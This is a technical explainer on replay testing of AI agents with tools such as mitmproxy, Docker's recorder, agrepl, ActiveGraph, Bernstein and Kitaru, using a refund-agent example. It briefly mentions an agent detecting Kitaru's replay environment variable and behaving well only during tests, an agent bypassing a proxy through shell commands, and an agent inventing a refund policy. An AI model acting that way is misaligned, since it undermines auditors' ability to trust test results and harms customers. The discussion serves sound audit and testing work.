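Live fallback is easy to leave on without noticing, because a replay in which every request matches looks the same under all six settings. In *Block or fail all requests not in the replay?*, a web developer recorded a simple login in Firefox and replayed it through mitmproxy. The recorded requests worked, but he could also open unrecorded sites such as Google and Newgrounds through the same proxy. He wanted to be certain that his tests would never reach a production system. He found that the older option `server_replay_kill_extra`, which does the same as the current setting `kill`, stopped unrecorded requests from going out, but his browser then waited for each one to time out instead of getting the immediate 404 he had hoped for.

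An AI agent that can make payments or run code could do more damage than a browser if its unrecorded requests reach real systems, and its operators may be just as unaware that this can happen.

The setting `kill` or `404` stops mitmproxy's replay code from forwarding unrecorded requests, but requests can still reach a real server in other ways. *Mitmproxy error behavior* describes a user's script that was supposed to handle every request itself. When an error occurred in the script or in mitmproxy, the proxy forwarded the request to the real server as if the script did not exist. An agent may also have a tool that doesn't use the proxy. mitmproxy's documentation warns that someone can bypass a rule that blocks HTTP requests by switching to another protocol, and an agent that can run shell commands could do that.

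As with VCR.py, the auditor should therefore also block network access and withhold the real credentials. A firewall outside the agent's machine can allow connections only to the model provider. Invalid credentials don't affect matching if they are in a header, because mitmproxy doesn't match on headers by default.

### Why Mozilla returns 404

Mozilla uses mitmproxy to test how fast Firefox loads web pages. It records a page once and plays the same responses to each new version of the browser, so a slower result must come from Firefox, not from a change to the site. Mozilla's *mozproxy* describes the software that starts the proxy for these tests.

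Replaying a recorded page can still produce requests that are not in the recording. For example, a script may build an image's name from the current date and time, so the replay requests an image that was never recorded. Mozilla inserts code into the page during recording so that such scripts behave the same way each time. This prevents these misses, but some unrecorded requests still occur.

Mozilla didn't want those requests to reach the live site, and mitmproxy at that time could only forward or kill them. A killed request can leave the browser waiting for a response, which makes the whole test fail. So Mozilla wrote a replay script that returns a 404 ("not found"), and the browser treats the request as finished and continues with the page. Mozilla had used versions of this script since mitmproxy 2.0.2. According to a Mozilla bug report about a later update, a developer who could no longer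 replace the replay script edited mitmproxy's source code to get the same behavior.

The old script stopped working with mitmproxy 7. A Mozilla engineer then copied the current replay code, changed the kill option to return a 404, and added an option to reverse the order of responses. In *Uplift enhancements to mitmproxy ServerPlayback addon as optional features*, davehunt later proposed contributing both changes to mitmproxy, and its maintainers were happy to include them as options. mitmproxy now has its own 404 setting and advises against the older kill option, but its list of options still has no setting for reversing the order.

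A 404 suits these tests because browsers routinely handle missing files. A page still loads without one of its images, and Mozilla can still measure the load time. But an agent bases its next action on the response to its last one, so a 404 can change what it does next.

### What an invented error does to an agent

If mitmproxy answers the reworded policy search with an error, the model reads about a failure that never happened at the search service. All its later actions depend partly on that failure, so the replay no longer tests the same situation as the original run.

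An MCP client expects a JSON message in response to a tool call, but mitmproxy's error responses are empty. The client either turns the empty response into a message for the model, such as "HTTP 404" or "the tool failed", or crashes. Two agents that use the same model can therefore read different messages after the same unrecorded call.

The choice of status code matters as well, because each code makes a different claim about the world:

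| Setting | What it suggests about the policy search | What it suggests about the refund of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| `kill` | The network failed | The network failed, and the payment may have gone through |
| `204` | The search worked and found nothing | The refund succeeded |
| `400` | The query was invalid | The request was invalid, perhaps because of the amount |
| `404` | The policy or the search tool does not exist | The order or the refund tool does not exist |
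| `500` | The search service is broken | The payment service is broken, and the payment may have gone through |

For a payment, 204 is the most misleading of these because it reports success. The agent may tell the customer that the refund of 400 is on its way, and nothing in the agent's messages will contradict it. With `kill` or `500`, a careful agent would look up the order again to see whether the refund went through. But mitmproxy has already used the stored response to that lookup, so the second lookup causes another miss and another error.

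A real service can also return a 404, for instance when asked for an order that does not exist. Testers of ordinary software face the same ambiguity. In *Return 500 instead of 404*, users of nock, a JavaScript library that imitates HTTP servers, discussed whether it should change its error code. A maintainer thought the change would make upgrading harder but might also reveal tests that had been passing by mistake. For example, a test of how a program handles a missing record will pass if nock returns a 404 because no stored response matched. An auditor can avoid this confusion by choosing an error code that does not appear in the recording.

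After an error, an agent may retry the call. This can repair a false miss if the second attempt uses the recorded wording, "refund window", because the agent then receives the stored policy and can continue as in the original run. More often, retries add more misses to the log. If the HTTP software sends each failed request four times in total and the model tries the tool three times, one unrecorded search produces 12 misses, which the auditor should count as one event.

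The agent may instead switch to another tool. If the policy search fails, it might look through old customer conversations for a similar case. The recording has no responses for that tool either, because the original agent never needed it. The agent might then pass the case to a human colleague. An auditor who sees only the outcome could conclude that a new version of the agent is worse at settling refunds, even though it would have settled this one if the search had worked.

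The agent may also make up a result. It might write that the shop accepts refunds within 60 days, even though no tool returned that rule, and pay the customer on that basis. This is a real fault, and the agent might do the same if the search service really failed. But it is evidence of how the agent handles errors, not that it would have invented a rule in the original situation, where the search returned the policy.

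An auditor can also study this behavior by injecting errors on purpose, but that is a separate experiment, in which the auditor chooses the tool, the moment and the error in advance and gives the same error to every version of the agent. When a replay answers unrecorded requests with errors, only the agents that depart from the recording receive them. If one version rewords its searches more often than another, it also receives more errors, and a comparison of their success rates will mix the effects of the rewording and the errors.

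A script can return a more informative text than mitmproxy's empty response. In davehunt's code, the 404 has an empty body, which the user could replace with a message. "Service temporarily unavailable" resembles a real failure and encourages the agent to retry. A message such as "No recorded response for this call" is accurate and discourages retries, but it also reveals to the model that it is in a replay, which may change how it acts. The log should mark whichever text the auditor chooses as invented, so that nobody later mistakes it for a response from the real tool.

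A second language model could also write a plausible response to the unrecorded call. This keeps the run going without contacting the real service, but the agent cannot distinguish the invented data from a real result.

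## Docker's agent recorder and agrepl: ignoring identifiers and header noise

VCR.py and mitmproxy leave the user to find out which parts of a request change from run to run. Some newer recorders built for AI agents decide part of this in advance. Docker's recorder ignores the random identifiers attached to tool calls, and agrepl sorts differences in HTTP headers into signal and noise. Both approaches assume that the ignored fields don't matter. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested whether such fields can change a model's decision.

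### A recorded model with live tools

Docker Agent, formerly called cagent, runs agents that a developer describes in a configuration file. With `--record`, it sends its requests to the model provider through a proxy and saves each request and response in a YAML cassette, according to Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026). With `--fake`, it returns the stored responses without contacting the provider.

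The proxy handles only the traffic with the model provider, so the tools run again during the replay. This is the reverse of a live-model replay. Rerunning the tools does little harm in Docker's own example, a code reviewer that reads files. But in the refund example, the stored model response contains `issue_refund(1041, 40)`, so the payment tool would pay the customer another 40.

In a Docker replay, the model's choices are fixed, so a request to the model can miss only if a tool returned something different or someone changed the program, its instructions or its input. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reran recorded commands from 111 agent runs on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. With normalisation rules fixed in advance, 80 of the runs (72%) replayed exactly. In the others, the median first mismatch came at step 26, and it was almost always in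 the text that a command printed, not in the files. For example, commands printed random tokens or listed items in an order that changes between runs. In a Docker replay, such text would become part of the next model request and could cause a miss.

The rules were fixed in advance, which matters because anyone can raise the share of exact replays afterwards by ignoring each field that differed.

Docker also suggests recording one session with an expensive model and trying 100 versions of the agent's configuration against it. These trials can't show how the model would respond to new instructions. The instructions are part of the model request, so a matcher that compares them finds no stored response for the new ones, and a matcher that ignores them returns the response to the old ones. Docker recommends a new recording when the instructions change significantly.

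### Why a new identifier can break every later match

The provider attaches an identifier to each tool call a model requests. The agent's program attaches the same identifier to the tool's result, so the model can tell which result belongs to which call. OpenAI generates these identifiers at random, and Docker says it normalises them before matching for this reason.

The following simplified extracts come from the second model request in the refund example, after the order lookup:

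```
Recorded request
  {"id": "call_7Qd2", "name": "lookup_order",
   "arguments": "{\"order\":1041}"}
  {"tool_call_id": "call_7Qd2", "content": "paid: 40"}

New request
  {"id": "call_Xk90", "name": "lookup_order",
   "arguments": "{\"order\":1041}"}
  {"tool_call_id": "call_Xk90", "content": "paid: 40"}

Both requests after normalisation
  {"id": "call_1", "name": "lookup_order",
   "arguments": "{\"order\":1041}"}
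  {"tool_call_id": "call_1", "content": "paid: 40"}
```

A program like this resends the whole conversation with each model call, so the identifier from the first lookup also appears in the third and fourth requests. Without normalisation, one new identifier would cause a false miss on every model call after the first, even if the agent did the same work.

If every model response comes from the cassette, each one includes its recorded identifier, so it causes no mismatch that OpenAI generates identifiers randomly. A new identifier appears when a model response is live or when the agent's program creates the identifiers itself.

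The replacement should preserve the link between calls and results. Suppose the agent looks up orders 1041 and 1042 in the same turn. If the recorder replaces both call identifiers with the same word, a request that assigns each result to the wrong order can look the same as the correct one. Numbering the identifiers in order of appearance, as in the extracts, avoids this.

### Which fields a recorder can safely ignore

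In January 2026, the documentation for Docker's recorder (pkg.go.dev, *fake*, 2026) described a matcher that normalises tool-call identifiers. pkg.go.dev's documentation for a later version describes the default matcher as normalising "dynamic fields", a broader term that it does not define. An auditor should read the code to find out which fields the matcher covers, or supply a custom matcher, which the recorder accepts.

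Some random identifiers change what a request does. For example, payment services often accept a key that the client generates once for each payment. If the client repeats a request with the same key, the service treats it as a retry and doesn't pay again, but if the key is new, the service makes a second payment. If a recorder ignores the key, an auditor can't tell from the replay whether the agent harmlessly retried a payment or tried to pay twice.

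When the matching key ignores an identifier, the recorder may still have to correct that identifier in the stored response. For example, an MCP client uses each request's number to pair it with a response. If the recorded request was number 3 and the replayed one is number 4, the replay system has to write 4 into the stored response before returning it.

Differences in JSON field order can also cause false misses. In *fix(test): improve go-vcr request matching logic*, Nering shows matching code from the tests of Crush, a coding agent. The code compares the two request bodies as text and, if they differ, parses the JSON and compares again. It also removes differences in line endings, which caused problems on Windows. But in the extracts above, the arguments are a string inside the JSON. Parsing the outer object leaves that string unchanged, so `{"order":1041,"amount":40}` and `{"amount":40,"order":1041}`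 still count as different unless the matcher parses the arguments too.

Khatchadourian gives a complete set of rules for standardizing JSON before hashing it. The software sorts the field names, removes optional spaces, keeps lists in their original order and preserves types, so that the number 40 remains different from the text "40". In most of his experiments it also adds a line break at the end, but in one it does not, so he never compares hashes between experiments. A recorder that made the same change in an update would fail to match any call in its older recordings.

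Docker's recorder removes headers such as `Authorization` and `X-Api-Key` before saving the cassette, which Docker says makes the file safe to share with the code. The file still contains the request bodies, which may include a customer's complaint or order history. Removing headers can also remove information the replay needs, such as the header that shows whether the provider sent its response all at once or as a stream of small pieces. When that header is missing, the recorder can look for signs of a stream in the body, according to pkg.go.dev.

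### Comparing two sessions by their tool calls

Docker has separate code for finding out whether an agent did something different in a second run. pkg.go.dev's *replay* (2026) describes how it works. The code divides each session into turns, one for each message from the model, and compares turns in the same position. Two turns match if they contain the same tool calls with the same arguments. The code reports one of three kinds of divergence:

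- `tool_calls`: both runs have a turn at this position, but the tools or arguments differ.
- `extra_turn`: the second run continued after the first had stopped.
- `missing_turn`: the second run stopped before the first.

The comparison leaves out the model's prose, because two runs almost always word things differently even when they do the same work. In an example from the documentation for Docker's evaluation command, the replayed agent scores 1.0, the maximum, for its tool use but only 0.447 on ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words two texts share.

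The other reason for leaving out prose is that the tool calls had the real-world effects, but a customer-service agent's messages can have them too. If the agent refunds 40 but tells the customer that 400 is on its way, the shop may have to honour the promise, and Docker's comparison would show no divergence.

If an agent delegates work to a subagent, the comparison includes the subagent's turns at the point of delegation. Otherwise two runs could look identical even if their subagents did different things.

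The comparison stops at the first divergence because everything after it may be a consequence of it. In the refund example, the output would look roughly like this:

```
turns_a: 4   turns_b: 4   turns_matched: 1
kind: tool_calls   turn_index: 1
  A: search_policy("refund window")
  B: search_policy("refund time limit")
```

Turn numbers start at 0, so the search is turn 1. The fourth turn is the agent's reply to the customer. The output doesn't mention the refund of 400 because a harmless rewording came first. An auditor can replace the wording of policy searches with a fixed text in both sessions and run the comparison again, which makes the refund the first divergence.

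Tool results do not count as turns either, because the model did not choose them. If the order lookup returned a payment of 40 in one run and 400 in the other, the output would show only that the agent issued different refunds. The auditor has to compare the tool results separately to find out whether they explain the difference.

### How agrepl looks up responses

*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, a command-line tool that records an agent's network traffic through a proxy. The proxy can read encrypted traffic because agrepl makes the computer trust the proxy's certificate. Like mitmproxy, agrepl works with agents written in any programming language, without changes to their code.

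To replay a run, agrepl starts the agent's program again and answers its requests from the recording. Model responses also come from the recording, so this is a full replay. agrepl uses a function K(s) to compute the matching key for looking up a stored response. The program has no access to the outside network, so agrepl cannot forward an unmatched request to a real service.

A different agrepl function, the `diff` command, compares two recorded runs and separates header differences that may matter from noise. Many websites send their responses through a content delivery network, a set of servers around the world that store copies of pages. These servers add their own headers, for instance to show which server answered. Such headers can change even when the content does not, so agrepl treats those changes as noise.

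Misclassifying a header does less damage in a comparison than in a matching key. If `diff` treats an important header as noise, an auditor may miss a difference, but both runs are still on file. The agent may receive the wrong response and act on it if a matching key ignores the same header. Whether a header is noise can also depend on the agent. A header that reports the number of requests left before the provider's limit changes constantly and looks like noise, but it matters to an agent that switches to a cheaper model when the number is low.

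The agrepl roadmap includes matching by JSON structure and "fuzzy/AI-based" matching. A language model might identify "refund window" and "refund time limit" as equivalent, which comparing characters can't do. But its result could vary between replays, so the same request might match a recorded response in one replay and not in the next.

### What 250 perfect replays show

Mudasiru ran 250 replays of five workloads and reports a perfect fidelity score of 1.0. The median time per step fell by 98.3% because the agent no longer waited for remote services.

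The result shows that the recording and lookup work for these five workloads, but it is weak evidence about others. Repeated replays of one recording mostly repeat the same test, so the result is closer to five observations than to 250. If the 250 replays were independent samples of everything agents do, a perfect score would put the failure rate below about 1.2% with 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/250)), but they aren't, so that bound doesn't apply.

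It also doesn't cover an agent that chooses new calls. Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out that a replay is deterministic because it uses stored model responses, while running a live model again is not. In agrepl, a hosted model can't run live because the replay has no network access. As in any full replay, an unrecorded call can therefore come only from the program around the model or the machine that program runs on.

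agrepl's *Strategic Comparison* rates agrepl's determinism as "strict (system-wide)" and VCR.py's as only "high (for HTTP)". A proxy records only network traffic, so the system-wide claim doesn't hold for a program that depends on the clock, random numbers or local files.

### Can an ignored field change a model's decision?

A matcher that ignores identifiers and JSON formatting can treat two requests as equal even though the model would receive different text. Khatchadourian's experiment tests whether such differences can affect a model's decisions. In a simulated bank, an AI assistant proposes changes to customers' accounts, and a judge chooses *allow*, *review* or *block* for each change before it takes effect. The experiment compares two judges. The generative judge is the same language model that runs the assistant, prompted separately to write a decision as JSON. The typed-choice judge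 is a different model that returns one of the three categories, along with a probability for each.

Khatchadourian drew 60 banking tasks at random and took the first situation in each that called for a judge. Nine tasks had none and seven exceeded a size limit, which left 44. He wrote each situation in four ways:

- the original text
- the same text with new tool-call identifiers
- the same text with reformatted JSON
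- the same text with both changes

Each judge saw every version three times, which makes 44 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 1,056 requests.

The software changed each identifier consistently, so calls and results stayed linked. It did not rename an identifier that also appeared in the arguments or the business text, a rule that would suit recorders too. It reformatted the JSON by reversing the order of the fields and adding spaces inside the text of the arguments. Khatchadourian also checked that each changed request differed when sent.

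Judges sometimes change their decision even when the request stays the same, so the measure has to subtract this ordinary variation. For each judge and situation:

F = the share of the three repeats in which the changed request and the original led to different decisions

U = the share of the three possible pairs of original requests that led to different decisions

E = F − U

E is the excess of changed decisions over the judge's own baseline. The published figure is the average, over all complete tasks, of E for the typed-choice judge minus E for the generative judge. Here is an invented example for one task:

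| Judge | Original, three times | Changed, three times | F | U | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative | allow, allow, review | review, review, allow | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Typed-choice | allow, allow, allow | allow, block, block | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The published figure for this task would be 2/3 − 1/3, or 33 percentage points. The generative judge changed its decision more often, but it was also less consistent to begin with.

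These are the results:

| Change | Complete tasks | Difference between judges (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New identifiers | 38 | +0.88 | −7.02 to +9.65 |
| Reformatted JSON | 40 | +8.33 | 0.00 to +17.50 |
| Both | 40 | +10.00 | +0.83 to +20.00 |

Only the differences between the judges are available, and these don't show how often either judge changed its decision. If new identifiers had raised both judges' rates by 20 points, the difference would be zero. The small figure in the first row, which corresponds to one changed comparison out of 114, is therefore not evidence that identifiers are harmless.

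A large difference is more informative, because if the two excesses are 10 points apart, at least one must be 5 points or more away from zero. The third row therefore suggests that formatting affected at least one judge, but the evidence is weak. The figure comes from a net 12 comparisons out of 120, and eight missing decisions ruled out the statistical tests Khatchadourian had planned. He also couldn't verify whether the providers used caches. If a provider reused its earlier decision for identical requests, the original would look more consistent than it was, and any change to the text would seem to have an effect.

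The experiment also has no correct answers to compare the decisions with, and it concerns judges rather than agents that choose their own tools. Still, it gives a reason to use normalisation only for matching. In a live-model replay, the system can compare simplified copies of two tool calls, but it should pass the stored tool response to the model unchanged.

An auditor should also keep the full text of every model request. Suppose a client software update after the recording changes the order of JSON fields in the request. If the agent then issues a refund of 400 instead of 40, Docker's session comparison will show the refund as the first divergence, although the model's input had already changed. An auditor who has both versions of the request can send each to the model several times to see whether the field order affects the refund.

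## ActiveGraph, Bernstein and Kitaru: strict and permissive replay of agents

If a recorder ignores some fields of a request, its developers have to guess which fields matter. ActiveGraph and Bernstein reduce this guesswork by hashing nearly everything that could affect the response. They return a stored response only if the new request produces the same hash. This makes misses more common, and both systems let the user choose what happens then. Kitaru offers that choice separately for each tool, and it normally runs the model live.

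### How ActiveGraph looks up a response

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, an open-source system that builds an agent from small pieces of code called behaviors. A behavior runs when a certain kind of event appears in a log, and whatever it does goes into the log as further events. In the refund example, the customer's complaint would trigger the order lookup, and the result would trigger the next model call.

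For a model call, ActiveGraph hashes the system message, the user messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format. For a tool call, it hashes the arguments and combines the hash with the tool's name. If the log has a response under the resulting key, ActiveGraph returns it without contacting the model or the tool.

A hash can't show how similar two requests are. An extra full stop in a tool definition changes it as completely as a new conversation would, so an auditor has to compare the texts of the requests to find out what changed. If an agent resends the whole conversation each time, one different word changes the hash of every later model request. ActiveGraph can limit this effect because each behavior can read a selected part of the stored data, called a view. Nakajima's example is an investment review of three companies. If the requests about each company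 contain only that company's data, a change to one company's documents causes no misses for the other two.

### Permissive replay, strict replay and the clock

ActiveGraph uses permissive mode by default when it loads a saved run. It takes the events from the log and serves every stored response whose key matches. If someone has edited a prompt, the new request has no match, so ActiveGraph sends it to the real model and records the response as a new event in the new run. In strict mode, ActiveGraph runs every behavior again and compares the resulting events with the log one by one. At the first difference, it raises an error that identifies the event.

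The comparison works only if the code gives the same result each time. Nakajima therefore forbids behaviors from directly reading the clock, drawing random numbers or creating random identifiers. They may contact the outside world only through ActiveGraph's own functions for models and tools. ActiveGraph doesn't check these rules when a programmer writes a behavior, so a violation shows up only in a replay. In Nakajima's example, a behavior that reads the clock passes permissive replay but fails strict replay.

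To see why, suppose that a behavior checks the shop's 30-day refund deadline like this:

```python
days = (date.today() - delivered).days
graph.add_object("refund_check",
                 {"days": days, "allowed": days <= 30})
```

With delivery on 10 June, as before, the code gives these results:

| Run | Does the code run? | Days | Allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 30 June | Yes | 20 | Yes | Saved in the log |
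| Permissive replay, 29 August | No | 20, from the log | Yes | Passes |
| Strict replay, 29 August | Yes | 80 | No | Error at this event |

According to Active Graph, permissive mode rebuilds the agent's state without running the behaviors again, so the faulty line never executes. This doesn't quite fit Nakajima's account, in which a behavior with an edited prompt makes a new model call, so an auditor who relies on permissive mode should test which code it runs. The programmer can fix the faulty line by taking the date from the event that triggered the behavior. That date is in the log, so the code computes 20 days in every replay.

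Nakajima calls a successful strict replay "a proof that the run is reproducible", which claims too much. A pass shows only that the code reproduced the logged events under the conditions of that replay. If the behavior saved only whether the refund was allowed, and the auditor replayed the run on 5 July, the code would compute 25 days and allow the refund again. The strict replay would pass even though the code still reads the clock.

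Like any full replay, strict replay doesn't test the model. To see how a changed agent behaves, a user can *fork* a run. ActiveGraph copies the events up to a chosen point and continues live from there. If the user changes a setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, only the steps from 150 onward have to run again. Nakajima acknowledges that a tool that affects outside systems does so the first time it runs, so a fork that makes a new refund call could issue a real refund.

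The paper presents a design and does not measure how often a live model diverges from the recording. Its example run produced 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and a second run produced an identical log. But all the responses came from files supplied with the software, so the identical log is evidence only that the surrounding code is repeatable.

### Bernstein's five-part key

Bernstein divides programming work into tasks and assigns them to agents. It can save a run's model calls and return the stored responses later. Bernstein's *Deterministic LLM replay (hermetic by default)* gives the key as

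K = SHA-256(model, prompt, provider, temperature, maximum number of tokens)

with a null character between the parts, so that the end of one can't be mistaken for the start of the next. If a request ran at temperature 0.7 in the original and runs at 0 in the replay, it is a miss.

Older versions of Bernstein hashed only the model and the prompt, so they would have returned the response recorded at 0.7 with no sign that the setting had changed. The wider key removes that false hit but makes every call in an older recording a miss. The fix given in the error message is to record the run again, which an auditor investigating a past incident can't do.

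The key contains the temperature as Python writes it in text, and Python writes 0 and 0.0 differently. Changing 0.0 to 0 in a settings file will therefore cause a miss on every call, unless another part of the program converts one into the other.

An agent may also send the same request twice and get different responses, for example when it retries a plan. Bernstein keeps a queue of responses for each key. If the recording has response A and then response B, the first request in the replay receives A, the second receives B, and a third is a miss. VCR.py also plays each response once by default, in the recorded order. Nakajima describes ActiveGraph's cache but doesn't explain there how the cache would tell the two requests apart. Even with a queue, two agents working in parallel could send identical requests in the opposite order from the recording and receive each other's responses.

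### Bernstein's default and its override

On a miss, Bernstein raises an error and aborts the run without calling the model. With `BERNSTEIN_REPLAY_ALLOW_LIVE_MISS=1`, it instead logs a warning for each miss and sends the request to the real model. This setting is meant for extending a recording, and the project advises against turning it on globally for automated tests or on machines that should have no network access.

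The warnings help an auditor distinguish two kinds of replay that could otherwise look the same. Bernstein also prints the number of hits and misses at the end. If there were no misses, every model response came from the recording. Any miss means the model made a new decision during the replay, and everything after it may depend on that decision.

Bernstein's *Action cache and replay* describes a separate feature that also stores tool calls, keyed by the model, a normalized prompt, the tool's name and the arguments. Its `replay` mode fails on a miss, while its `hybrid` mode makes a live call and saves the result. It records shell commands but doesn't replay them, because they can change files or contact other machines. When the cache reaches its size limit, 500 MB by default, it deletes the least recently used entries, so a miss may mean only that the stored response was deleted.

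The command `bernstein replay` displays the saved events and executes nothing when given a run identifier. If it is given a task identifier instead, it resubmits the task as a new one and the agents make fresh calls, according to Bernstein's *Replay & Replay-Filter*. An auditor who wants to avoid live calls should check that they have entered a run identifier.

### Finding the first difference in Bernstein's journal

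Bernstein also keeps a journal of each run, in which every entry has a hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, event type, hash of the event's content, n)

Each hash depends on the one before it. If two runs differ at entry 12, their hashes match through entry 11 and differ from entry 12 on, so the first mismatch shows where the runs diverged. The journal stores times, but the hashes exclude them because otherwise no two runs would match. The hashes show only the position of the divergence, so an auditor has to read the two entries to learn what changed.

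The model may receive different text from two identical requests, because a provider may shorten a long conversation on its own servers before the model processes it. Bernstein adds an entry to the journal whenever the provider reports such a change. It also records whether its connection to the provider can detect these reports, so that readers don't take a journal with no such entries as evidence that nothing changed.

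### Kitaru's policy for each tool

Kitaru, an open-source tool from ZenML, replays a recorded run, which it calls a session, by running the agent's code and model again from the start. The user sets a policy for the tools, and ZenML's *Guides* lists four sources for a tool's response: the recording, a fixed response written by the user, the real tool, or a language model that makes one up. At least one of Kitaru's adapters, the one for agents built with the PydanticAI framework, doesn't support the last option yet.

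A policy that uses the recording also needs a rule for misses. In ZenML's *Replay a failure and fork it*, the recommended policy is

```json
{"default": {"type": "history",
             "scope": "baseline",
             "on_miss": "fail"}}
```

Here `history` takes responses from recorded calls, `baseline` limits them to the session being replayed, and `fail` stops the run at the first call with no match. The alternative to `fail` is `error_result`, which gives the agent an error and lets it continue.

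For the refund agent, an auditor could take the order lookup and the refund from the recording and answer every policy search with a fixed response, the policy text from the original run. The search for "refund time limit" would then succeed, and the refund of 400 would stop the replay. A fixed response has the same weakness as a loose matching rule, because a search for shipping costs could also receive the refund text.

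If the user sets no policy, Kitaru sends tool calls to the real tools, which carries the dangers already described for mitmproxy. ZenML warns that a replayed refund will then "refund the card again". If the network fails while the user is starting a replay, the server may have created it without the user knowing, and a second attempt starts another one. With live tools, each replay could refund the customer.

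ZenML suggests handling an unrecorded call by writing a fixed response, returning an error, or widening the `scope`. One of its examples sets the scope to a whole group of sessions (a "cohort") and still makes the replay fail if there is no match. A wider scope finds more matches, but some may come from the wrong time. For example, another session could contain a `lookup_order(1041)` call made a week after the refund. If the replay used that response, the agent would see that the order had already been refunded and might correctly refuse to pay.

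A replay can also fail on a call that Kitaru did find in the recording. Suppose a search failed in the original run, the tool used PydanticAI's retry signal to ask the model to try again, and the agent recovered. According to ZenML's *Pydantic AI*, Kitaru replays the failure as a different error with the same text, and that error aborts the run unless the agent's code catches it.

Kitaru also sets an environment variable, `KITARU_REPLAY_ID`, in replayed runs only. ZenML offers it for agents that must behave differently in a replay. An auditor should search the agent's code for this variable, since an agent whose code checks it could behave well only during tests. An agent that can run shell commands could also read the variable.

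### Observed, reproduced and forked runs

ZenML recommends comparing three sessions. The *observed* session is the original recording. The *reproduced* session is a control replay, with nothing deliberately changed. The *forked* session is a replay with one change, such as a new model or a new system prompt. If the reproduced session differs too much from the observed one, ZenML advises stopping, because no fork of that recording can be trusted.

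The order matters because a fork differs from the original run in more than the deliberate change. It runs on a different day, perhaps on a different machine or with newer software, and its tool responses come from a file. Suppose an auditor skips the control replay, changes the system prompt, and sees the agent refuse the refund. The cause may be the new prompt, or it may be the date, if the agent now counts 80 days since delivery. If it is the date, the agent would also refuse in a control replay on the same day, and the auditor would know that the refusal can occur without the new prompt.

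The control replay shares the new date, machine and stored tool responses with the fork. If it behaves like the original, those differences had no visible effect, and the deliberate change is the main remaining explanation for anything new in the fork. The fork should therefore be compared with the control replay. ZenML's sample code compares the fork's scores with those of the original session, which is equivalent only if the control replay matched the original. Running the control and the fork close together also reduces the chance that the provider updates the model or its servers in between.

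The two runs also need the same tool policy. If the control used live tools and the fork used recorded ones, the runs would differ in their tools as well as in the change the auditor meant to test.

### Where one control replay is not enough

ZenML's reasoning works well if an unchanged agent does the same thing every time, but a live model may not. Suppose the unchanged agent pays 400 instead of the correct 40 in one run out of five, and an auditor tests a new prompt that has no effect.

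If the original run paid 40, the control replay has an 80% chance of also paying 40. If it does, the auditor will go on to the fork, which has a 20% chance of paying 400. When the fork pays 400, the auditor will blame a harmless prompt for a fault the agent already had.

The error is larger if the original run was faulty, which is the usual reason for an investigation. The control replay then reproduces the payment of 400 only 20% of the time. In the other 80%, the auditor must stop under ZenML's rule, so a rare fault is hard to investigate. An auditor who repeats the control until it pays 400, and then runs one fork, has an 80% chance of seeing the fork pay 40, in which case the useless prompt will appear to have fixed the fault.

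Testing many sessions doesn't remove this problem if they were chosen because they had failed. ZenML's *Introducing the new Kitaru* gives "12 of 14 sessions improved" as an example of a useful result. If all 14 were recordings of the fault above, a change with no effect would on average turn about 11 of them into correct refunds (14 × 0.8 = 11.2). Kitaru can score the original sessions alongside the new ones, but the originals are all failures because of how they were chosen. The auditor also needs to run the unchanged agent on the same 14 cases, more than once if its results vary.

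Misses can also distort the comparison. With `on_miss` set to `fail`, a fork that makes an unrecorded call produces no finished session to score. If the auditor compares only the forks that finished, the comparison leaves out the cases where the new prompt changed the agent's calls most. The report should include the number of forks that stopped and the calls that stopped them.

### Strict or permissive by default

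The three systems have different defaults:

| System | Default | Other setting |
|---|---|---|
| ActiveGraph, loading a run | An unmatched model request goes out live | Strict mode stops at the first different event |
| Bernstein, stored model calls | A miss aborts the run | A miss causes a warning and a live call |
| Kitaru, tool calls | All calls go to the real tools | Recorded responses, with a failure or an error on a miss |

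Bernstein's strict default is meant to guarantee that a run started as a replay is one. Warlock.js' *Record / replay testing*, which describes a similar recorder for model calls, argues that a test in replay mode is supposed to run offline and give the same result each time, and that falling back to a live call would silently undo both. Strict replay is still optional in Warlock.js. The default mode records any request that isn't already in the recording, which is convenient while a programmer is writing the test, but *Record / replay testing* recommends strict replay for automated tests.

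The argument for a permissive default is that people replay agents to change them. If a developer edits one prompt, a strict replay stops there, while ActiveGraph's permissive mode makes the new call and reuses the stored responses that still match. ZenML makes a related objection to systems that recover from a crash by rerunning the code against a log. These systems require the code to repeat exactly the same operations, so changing the code during a run breaks the recovery.

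For an audit, a strict default is safer. If someone forgets to choose a setting, the replay stops at an unrecorded call and the auditor notices at once. With a permissive default, the same mistake can lead to a real payment, or to a mixture of old and new responses that looks like a faithful replay. ZenML's own guide also recommends recorded responses for any tool with side effects, although Kitaru uses live tools by default.

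Warlock.js and ZenML also interpret a miss differently. Warlock.js treats it as a fault in the test setup, while ZenML says that an unrecorded tool call means the fork took a new path, which is "information, not noise". Each view suits its own kind of replay. Warlock.js returns stored model responses, so a new request usually comes from a change in the program or the test. Kitaru runs the model live, so the model may have chosen something new. But ZenML's description overlooks false misses, such as the reworded policy search. The auditor can treat a miss as evidence about the change only after reading the call and checking that unchanged replays don't also produce it.

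## Chronicle: matching calls by their position in the run

Chronicle looks up a stored response by the call's position, whereas ActiveGraph and Bernstein use the call's content. The second call to a tool receives the second response that the tool gave in the original run, whatever the call contains. Chronicle therefore returns a recorded response when the agent rewords a search, but also when it requests a refund of the wrong amount.

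### Numbering the calls

A developer marks each function that Chronicle should record with a one-line annotation. Chawla and Koul call a marked function a *boundary*. A boundary may call the model, call a tool or make a routing decision. Each time the program runs one, Chronicle saves the input, the output and some metadata in an *envelope*. It identifies the envelope by the function's name and a number. If the agent calls its model three times, the envelopes are `agent[1]`, `agent[2]` and `agent[3]`.

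For a replay, the user chooses which boundaries to *stub*. When the program reaches a stubbed boundary, Chronicle returns a stored output without running the function. The kth call to a boundary receives the output in that boundary's kth envelope.

Chronicle counts calls separately for each name, so an extra call to one tool doesn't shift the responses of another. With VCR.py's default rule, a second order lookup received the refund policy, and the policy search received the refund confirmation. For that second lookup, Chronicle would look for `lookup_order[2]`, which isn't in the recording, and raise an error.

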